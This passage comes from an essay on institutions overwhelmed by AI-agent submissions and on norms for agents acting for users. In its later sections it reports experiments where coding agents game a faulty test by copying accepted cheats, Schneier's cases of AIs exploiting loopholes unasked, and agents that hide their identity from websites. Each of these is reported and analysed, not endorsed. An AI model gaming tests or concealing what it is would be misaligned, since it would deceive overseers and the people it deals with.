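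The cap also affects researchers who don't submit applications in bulk. UC Davis warns its researchers that leading one part of a large joint application counts towards the six. Resubmissions count too. Someone who has revised three proposals at the reviewers' request and is leading parts of two joint applications has one application left for a new idea, and may turn down the next colleague who asks for help.

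### Reviewing as the price of submitting

Senders could also do some of the reviewing that their submissions require. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes this for journals where AI agents publish research. An agent's operator earns credits by reviewing other papers properly and uses them to submit, and a paper that needs more evaluation requires more credits. The credits and obligations belong to the operator rather than to the agent because an agent with a bad reputation could easily return as a copy under another name.

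If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits ten papers owes thirty reviews. The supply of reviews therefore grows with the number of papers, so the journal doesn't have to limit submissions. But Törnberg expects some operators to write superficial reviews or make deals with each other, and suggests reviewing the reviews. If one in five reviews is itself reviewed, each paper needs 3.6 reviews instead of three.

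Agents can write all of these reviews in minutes, but three agents running on the same model may miss the same mistake. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different models. He runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal with rules like these, but presents no results from it yet.

Among people, the arrangement could work where senders can judge each other's work, as academics and experienced programmers can. It wouldn't work for refunds, because people wouldn't want one customer to decide another's claim. It is also hard on newcomers, since a student submitting a first paper has no credits and may not be ready to review. A journal could lend everyone their first three credits, but then it would have to stop people from opening new accounts to borrow again.

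### Proving that each account is a different person

People can get around bans and caps by opening new accounts, as some reporters did after the curl project banned them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that requiring people to log in doesn't prevent this, and that someone can log in and then let an agent take over.

Personhood credentials, an idea Steven Adler and colleagues set out in 2024, would make it much harder for one person to have many accounts. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single credential. The credential shows a website that its holder is a real person who doesn't already have an account there. It doesn't reveal who they are or whether two sites have the same visitor. One existing system, from the World Foundation, recognises people by scanning their irises. Shahidi and colleagues think such systems can protect privacy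 but would need very wide adoption to make a large difference.

Suppose an open-source project allows each account three open pull requests. Someone with 500 accounts could open 1,500, and a one-per-person credential would cut this to three. But if 500 different people each ask an agent to open three, the project still gets 1,500. The credential shows how many people are behind the submissions, but not whether any of them took care. People can also lend their credentials. An industry facing an expensive rule could pay 20,000 residents $5 each to let an agent comment for them, and might consider the $100,000 total cheap.

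Other proposals would identify the agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a public registry that would list what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000 before a certain date. Anyone dealing with an agent could look it up, and any action beyond its limits would fail, as a card payment over the limit does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends that organisations turn away any customer's agent that isn't registered. This could help a bank tell whether a customer sent the agent, but it wouldn't reduce the number of requests from agents that customers did send. A shop could also use the rule to justify refusing agents that are good at claiming refunds.

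Any credential shuts out some people, because they have no identity documents or smartphone, or don't want their eyes scanned. If 5% of the 17 million people in the South Coast air district couldn't or wouldn't get one, 850,000 residents would lose their say. Others would be afraid to use theirs. An employee who wants to tell a regulator about a danger at work has to trust that the system hides their name, because most people can't check the mathematics. A limit of one account per person would also affect people with good reasons to use two names on the same site, for example to ask about an illness.

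### Random audits

An institution can also check a few submissions at random and accept the rest unchecked. Suppose a million people claim $50 each from a settlement and checking a claim costs $5. Checking 2% of the claims costs $100,000, compared with $5 million for all of them. A liar then has a 98% chance of getting $50 and a 2% chance of paying a penalty, and so loses money on average if the penalty is more than $2,450. The random checks also give an unbiased estimate of how many claims are false, which checking only suspicious claims can't do.

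The penalty has to be that large because audits are rare, so penalizing an honest buyer by mistake is costly for them. If the auditors insist on a receipt, a buyer who threw theirs away faces the same risk as someone who never bought the product, and has just as little reason to claim. Audits therefore suit cases where honest people can usually prove their claims, perhaps with a card statement. The administrator must also be able to collect the penalty, which is impossible if the claimant is invented. A deposit or an identity check would help, though few people would bother with either for $50.

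Penalties are easier to enforce against researchers, who have employers and want more grants. According to UMass Lowell's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, if NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the researcher for possible misconduct, suspend the grant or end it. These penalties would frighten most scientists, but only if NIH can tell who used AI.

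### Detectors and false accusations

Suppose NIH ran an AI detector on 35,000 applications, and it flagged 90% of those that AI substantially wrote and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. The table shows how much the results depend on how many applicants broke the rule.

| Share that AI substantially wrote | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
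| 5% | 1,575 | 665 | 30% |
| 50% | 15,750 | 350 | 2% |

If there are few offenders, three in ten of those flagged are innocent, even though the detector correctly clears 98% of honest applicants. If there are many, almost none of those flagged are innocent, but NIH would have to investigate 16,100 applications. In either case, a flag can justify a closer look but not a penalty.

NIH's rule is also hard to apply by looking only at the text. It allows applicants to use AI for limited help with administrative work, but says that an application "substantially developed by AI" doesn't contain the applicant's own ideas. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag a scientist who had a good idea and let a chatbot write it up, and would miss one who took a chatbot's idea and wrote every word by hand. Institutions that mainly want good work would do better to judge its quality than to try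 to detect AI use.

### Letting an AI read first

Obadia (2026), in a programme plan for the British research agency ARIA, expects that with AI agents, both negotiating things and checking them will take little effort. The easiest way to use AI for checking is triage, where it sorts submissions so that people read only the more promising ones.

One attempt in Britain caused an outcry. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that an AI tool rejected half of the proposals in a competition for cybersecurity researchers before any human had read them. UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, funded the competition.

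Using an AI tool to reject half the proposals halves the reading, but it can hide the tool's mistakes. If the tool rejects 100 of 200 proposals, including two of the 20 excellent ones, nobody will notice because nobody reads the rejected proposals. If the organisers check a random 20 of them, they have only a 36% chance of seeing at least one of the two. They would learn more by testing the tool on earlier competitions in which people read every proposal. Even a tool that passes this test may get worse with use, since applicants can have their own AI rewrite a proposal until a similar tool accepts it.

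A safer design lets the tool decide what people read first, as Clarke's software does at *Clarkesworld*, and leaves rejection to a human, though this saves less time. NIH has kept people in charge throughout and cut back on committee discussion instead. Three reviewers still write a critique of every application, but committees now discuss only the best 30–35%, down from about half. The middle third can still win funding without a discussion. NIH forbids reviewers to use AI for their critiques, so AI has made applications quicker to write but not critiques.

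### Tests that a program can run

Dwork and Naor regretted that their puzzles served only to deter people, and hoped someone would find a puzzle whose solution was also useful. Stenberg asks people who report flaws in curl to send a program that triggers the flaw, which is close to what Dwork and Naor hoped for. The program can be hard to produce, but a maintainer can check it within minutes by running it.

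This is probably the best replacement for effort where it is available, because it makes checking easier and adds very little work for honest senders if their agents can write the program. But it works only for questions that have a definite answer. It can show that a flaw exists but not whether the flaw matters. Nobody has a similar test for a short story, an objection to a housing estate or the promise in a cover letter that the applicant really wants the job.

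### One ranking instead of a hundred applications

Agents might make some of those cover letters unnecessary. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could bring deferred acceptance, a matching method David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, into ordinary job markets. Each candidate ranks the jobs and each employer ranks the candidates. Every candidate applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected candidates apply to their next choice, and an employer can drop the applicant it has kept if a better one applies. The process ends when no rejected candidate has anywhere left to apply.

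Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a job at a hospital to one at a school, and the hospital prefers Ben. Both apply to the hospital, which keeps Ben. Ana then applies to the school and gets the job. She would rather be at the hospital, but it wouldn't swap Ben for her. Gale and Shapley's method always produces matches like this, where no candidate and employer would both rather have each other. Candidates also can't get a better job by lying about their preferences, so employers don't have to work out who is sincere.

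Few job markets use the method, partly because nobody wants to rank thousands of jobs. An agent could rank them from a description of what someone likes. In an experiment that Shahidi and colleagues describe, people who do small online jobs described the kinds they preferred. A language model used these descriptions to rank a large set of jobs, and its rankings were more accurate than the workers' own rankings of a smaller set.

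The employers' rankings are harder to get. A candidate's agent can report truthfully that she wants the job, but a letter from her agent won't help the hospital much in finding out whether she would be good at it. The hospital would have to rely on references, interviews or a trial shift. Enough employers would also have to join and wait for the results, and a hospital that is short of nurses may prefer to hire the first good one it meets.

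## Norms for agents that act on someone's behalf

Most of those redesigns need somebody at the institution to build and run them, and a museum or a volunteer project may have nobody to spare. But a handful of companies build the agents that most people use, and each company can change how millions of agents behave by changing one model.

Developers' choices therefore have large effects. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, and one in 10,000 asks it this year to open fifty pull requests to improve a CV. One person's fifty would add little to what open-source maintainers already receive, but together these users send 500,000. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. By deciding how the model responds to such a request, the developer in effect chose this outcome, though none of the users did.

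### What if every copy did this?

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. The usual objection, that not everyone will follow them, is weaker for an AI model because its copies tend to treat similar requests alike.

A developer can test whether an agent should give a certain kind of help by asking whether the institution at the other end could still do its job if every copy of the agent gave that help to everyone likely to ask for it. The test counts only likely requests. A bakery would run out of bread if the whole country ordered from it, but an agent has no reason to refuse to buy a loaf there, because the whole country is unlikely to order.

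Suppose a buyer asks an agent to claim a refund for a lamp that really arrived broken. If every copy of the agent helps with such requests, more buyers with broken lamps will claim and the shop's costs will rise, but the request passes because the shop is only paying what it promised.

It would pass the test even if the institution had budgeted on the assumption that some entitled people wouldn't claim, as some benefit agencies do. An agent has no fair way to choose which entitled people should go without. The test is therefore whether the institution can still serve its purpose, even if its old budget is no longer enough.

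An agent should help a user write a planning objection that the user believes in, but it should keep the letter short and give only the reasons the user actually has. A planning officer who takes two minutes a page needs ten hours to read one-page letters from 300 residents, and 1,600 hours if each letter is 160 pages. If a neighbour has already made a point well, one sentence of agreement is enough.

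The fifty pull requests take up maintainers' time and don't help the users either, because a recruiter who sees fifty merged changes on every CV learns nothing from them. The agent could instead offer to help fix one fault in a program the user relies on, and explain the fix until the user can answer a maintainer's questions.

A single copy can't apply the test very well because it has access to only one conversation, not to what the other copies are doing. The company that runs it can count what all its agents send, such as 5,000 pull requests to one project in a week, and can slow them down. Some of the restraint therefore has to come from the company.

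### Five candidate norms

Working through the test for every request would be slow and unreliable. A developer could instead train a model to follow a few rules that usually lead to the same answer.

An agent should not make even small false statements to the people it deals with. An applicant may not mind a letter that claims a lifelong interest in a firm they had never heard of. But if every copy of the agent writes such letters, employers have no reason to believe the sincere ones.

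An agent that contacts someone directly should say that it is an agent. The recipient can then count messages from agents separately or ask to hear from the person the agent acts for. The agent needn't name its user, so an employee could still report a danger at work anonymously. The rule wouldn't apply to someone who gets an agent's help with a letter, corrects it and sends it themselves.

It should obey limits that the recipient has posted, such as a cap on open pull requests or a robots.txt file.

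An agent should submit only what the person it acts for has read and endorses. This restores some of the effort that agents remove, and people who send more have to do more of it. Reading one refund claim takes half a minute, while reading fifty pull requests at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours, worth $167 at $20 an hour. Many people will approve things they haven't read, as they do with terms of service, so the agent might ask them to explain a change in one sentence before it sends anything. A saver shouldn't have to approve every transfer between two accounts, though, because nobody at the bank has to read it.

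The last rule is the hardest to state. An agent shouldn't use a rule's wording against its evident purpose.

### Loopholes without malice

Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, calls this kind of behaviour a hack, a term from computer security. One of his definitions is "something that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers". Tax loopholes fit this definition, as did the curved hockey stick. Schneier expects people to ask AIs to find loopholes in financial rules and tax law. He worries more about AIs that exploit a loophole without being asked, because we might never find out.

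Schneier's examples come mostly from older and simpler systems. A researcher who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things found that it had learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier argues that such things happen because people never state a goal completely. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to add that the friend mustn't snatch a stranger's cup. He also cites Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might do the same without knowing that it was cheating, and its programmers might be satisfied with the result.

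An agent told to delay a building project could make a similar mistake. It might flood the council with separate points because the council has to read them all, even though the user only wanted a fair hearing.

It seems reasonable for an agent to respect only purposes that an institution would state openly. A shop will readily say that refunds are for people whose goods arrived broken. An agent that collects every reward point defeats the purpose of a bank that expected customers to forget them, but few banks would advertise that purpose. This standard won't settle every case, since tax authorities and taxpayers have long argued about the purpose of particular rules. When the purpose is unclear, the agent should tell its user and let the user decide.

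### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for people and businesses that use its models, and the company may warn, slow down or suspend those who break them. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples for agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* instead describes how the model itself should behave. The table compares the five norms with the closest rules in these documents.

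| Norm | Closest published rule | What that rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make no false statements to outsiders | Anthropic bans fraud, fake reviews and fake personas | Small exaggerations, such as an invented interest in an employer |
| Say that an agent is acting | Anthropic bans bots that claim to be human | Whether an agent must say so when nobody asks |
| Obey posted limits | Anthropic bans getting around other services' terms | What to do about terms that mainly protect a company from competition |
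| Submit only what the principal has read | Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk advice and documents | Refund claims, pull requests and other everyday submissions |
| Don't use a rule's wording against its purpose | OpenAI wants agents to fill in unstated details while controlling side effects | Whether a longer queue for everyone else counts as a side effect |

The wording about side effects comes from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives examples of harm, such as a wrong medication dose or false information about a person that spreads on social media. A single task can cause this kind of harm. The harm from the fifty pull requests is harder to catch by checking one task at a time, because each request may look fine and the damage comes from the total.

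Anthropic's examples for agents come closer to addressing volume. They include spamming government services, managing many accounts to get around a platform's safeguards, and reporting people in bulk through abuse reporting systems. But "spam" could be read broadly or narrowly. A journalist who sends the same records request to 200 councils is doing something lawful and often useful, and so is a harassment victim who reports fifty abusive messages. A published threshold or a few worked examples would help users know what is allowed.

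Anthropic's review requirement, which covers preparing legal documents for someone to sign or file, could also bring back a cost that AI had removed. A business that helps people sue without a lawyer would have to pay a qualified person to check each complaint. That check protects customers from bad drafting, but its cost may price out the poorest.

### How agents behave when other agents cheat

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI has started to use to measure whether models follow its Model Spec. An agent may also behave well when tested alone but worse when it can see what other agents get away with.

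*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem and some tests for checking its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

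Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems probably tempt a whole team more than others. In another experiment Vaid planted the teammates' code, which removes this difficulty:

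| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the top row probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents in a team chat worked better than rejection, although most agents ignored the warnings once the system had accepted a cheat.

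Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap probably overstates one neighbour's influence, because agents with a cheating neighbour were also more likely to be in a network where the problem made cheating tempting. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

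These were all programming tasks with a broken test, which are very different from a refund or a planning letter. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, many agents broke a rule they had been given, so they weren't simply missing context in the way Schneier describes. They often wrote in their reasoning that they did so because an earlier cheat had been accepted.

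Open-source projects and public dockets keep similar records. An agent can learn what gets merged by reading thousands of earlier pull requests, including bad ones that were accepted. Developers should therefore test agents in settings where other agents have already broken the rules. Vaid's results also suggest that a project could benefit from hiding bad submissions as well as rejecting them, though the experiments didn't test this.

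There is less evidence on whether agents identify themselves. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's page fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's claim that Meta's assistant Muse doesn't identify itself when it shops. Amazon has an interest in making this claim because it competes for the same shoppers.

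### Loyalty, competition and lawful rights

An agent that holds back may seem disloyal to the person it works for. Perplexity, an AI company whose browser Comet can shop for its user, made a version of this argument when Amazon tried to block Comet. Payments Dive quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon doesn't believe in people's right to have an assistant act for them.

People need agents that take their side, particularly against companies with large legal departments. An agent can do this within limits, just as a good lawyer fights for a client without lying to the judge, and few clients would call that a betrayal. Users also benefit from what the agent protects, since someone who asks for fifty pull requests relies on software that the maintainers look after. But a loyal agent doesn't hold back in secret. If it shortens an objection or sends one pull request instead of fifty, it should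 tell the user, who can then send the rest by hand. Without this rule, a company that earns commission from a shop could have its agent quietly neglect refund claims and describe this as restraint.

Restraint carries a commercial risk, because users may leave for an agent that does whatever they ask. Some certainly will, and anyone can run an open model with no such rules. But many people who cause trouble mean well, as Lamb believes of most newcomers to DataFusion, and probably wouldn't insist on fifty fixes. They may be happy if the agent suggests one careful fix instead. Restraint can also be a commercial advantage if recipients know which agent they are dealing with. A shop that has found one company's agents honest could refund their users at once and make everyone else wait. Determined cheats will still pick the least scrupulous agent available, so institutions need their own defences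 too.

The objection I find hardest to answer would be about power, and it doesn't depend on bad motives.

A few companies that voters can't remove would decide how far millions of people may go in using their lawful rights. A resident who wants to send ten objections may be a nuisance, but the council should make that judgment.

The norms limit this power in one way, because the institution sets the posted limits and the agent only follows them. Where there is no limit, an agent could warn its user that a 160-page objection will probably do less good than a short one, then send the long one if the user insists. It would refuse only if asked to lie, hide what it is, or get around a rule set by someone with the authority to set it. This would let through some harmful floods of submissions, including the fifty pull requests if the project had no cap and the user had really read them all. That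 seems acceptable, because the project can introduce a cap in an afternoon, whereas a citizen can do very little about an AI company that has quietly decided they complain too much.

### Signing an agent's requests

Rules about agents are hard to enforce if nobody can tell who each agent acts for, and the label a program sends to a website can be false.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the label with a signature, which is harder to fake. The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. The signature covers the website's address and expires, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or much later.

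A valid signature shows which company's agent is visiting. It doesn't show whether the request is honest or which person sent the agent. To identify the person, a site would need something like a personhood credential. Signatures also don't stop unsigned agents from passing for ordinary browsers. Sites can encourage signing by giving signed agents higher limits or faster service. If they use signatures mainly to block agents, developers will have a good reason not to sign.

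### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are already in court over that conflict. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. In a letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of actively concealing what its agents were doing. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

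A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026. An appeals court soon suspended the order, then threw it out on 4 August. The appeals court was the first at the federal level to consider how the computer fraud law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool. They reasoned that the user visits Amazon's site with the tool's help, so Perplexity itself probably doesn't "access" Amazon's computers. They were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for using an agent. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject that interpretation.

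The ruling concerns only a preliminary order and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. In a footnote, the court adds that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' unintended effects, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

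Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, Constantin reports. It had started blocking Muse the evening before, and Muse's users now saw a message that unauthorised agents break the terms they had agreed to. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but this reason is less sympathetic because many shoppers would be glad to skip those parts.

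Amazon is right that agents should identify themselves. But Perplexity had reason to expect that Comet would be blocked if it did, just as newcomers to some open-source projects expect an automatic rejection if they admit to using AI. A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid very large shops and banks to refuse an agent merely because it compares prices or moves savings. These companies could still limit traffic and block agents that commit fraud. Small sites should probably stay free to refuse any agent, because they have less power over customers and fewer staff to handle the visits.

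### Who pays when an agent does wrong

If an agent's visit to a site counts as the user's, the user may also be the one breaking the site's terms. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could get into serious legal trouble just for not checking whether each site allowed their agent. He also thinks a company that does enough to help its users might become legally responsible itself, but nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

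Making users responsible for what their agents say works well for facts that only the users know. Someone who tells an agent that an undamaged lamp arrived broken should be responsible for the lie. But this rule works badly for mistakes that users can't see. Suppose an agent handles ten million refund requests a year and invents a detail in one of every thousand, costing a shop $40 each time. Shops lose $400,000 a year, but hardly any user is involved in more than one false claim, and no shop will sue a customer over $40. The developer could find the fault by checking a few thousand requests, and would have a reason to do so if shops could recover their losses from it.
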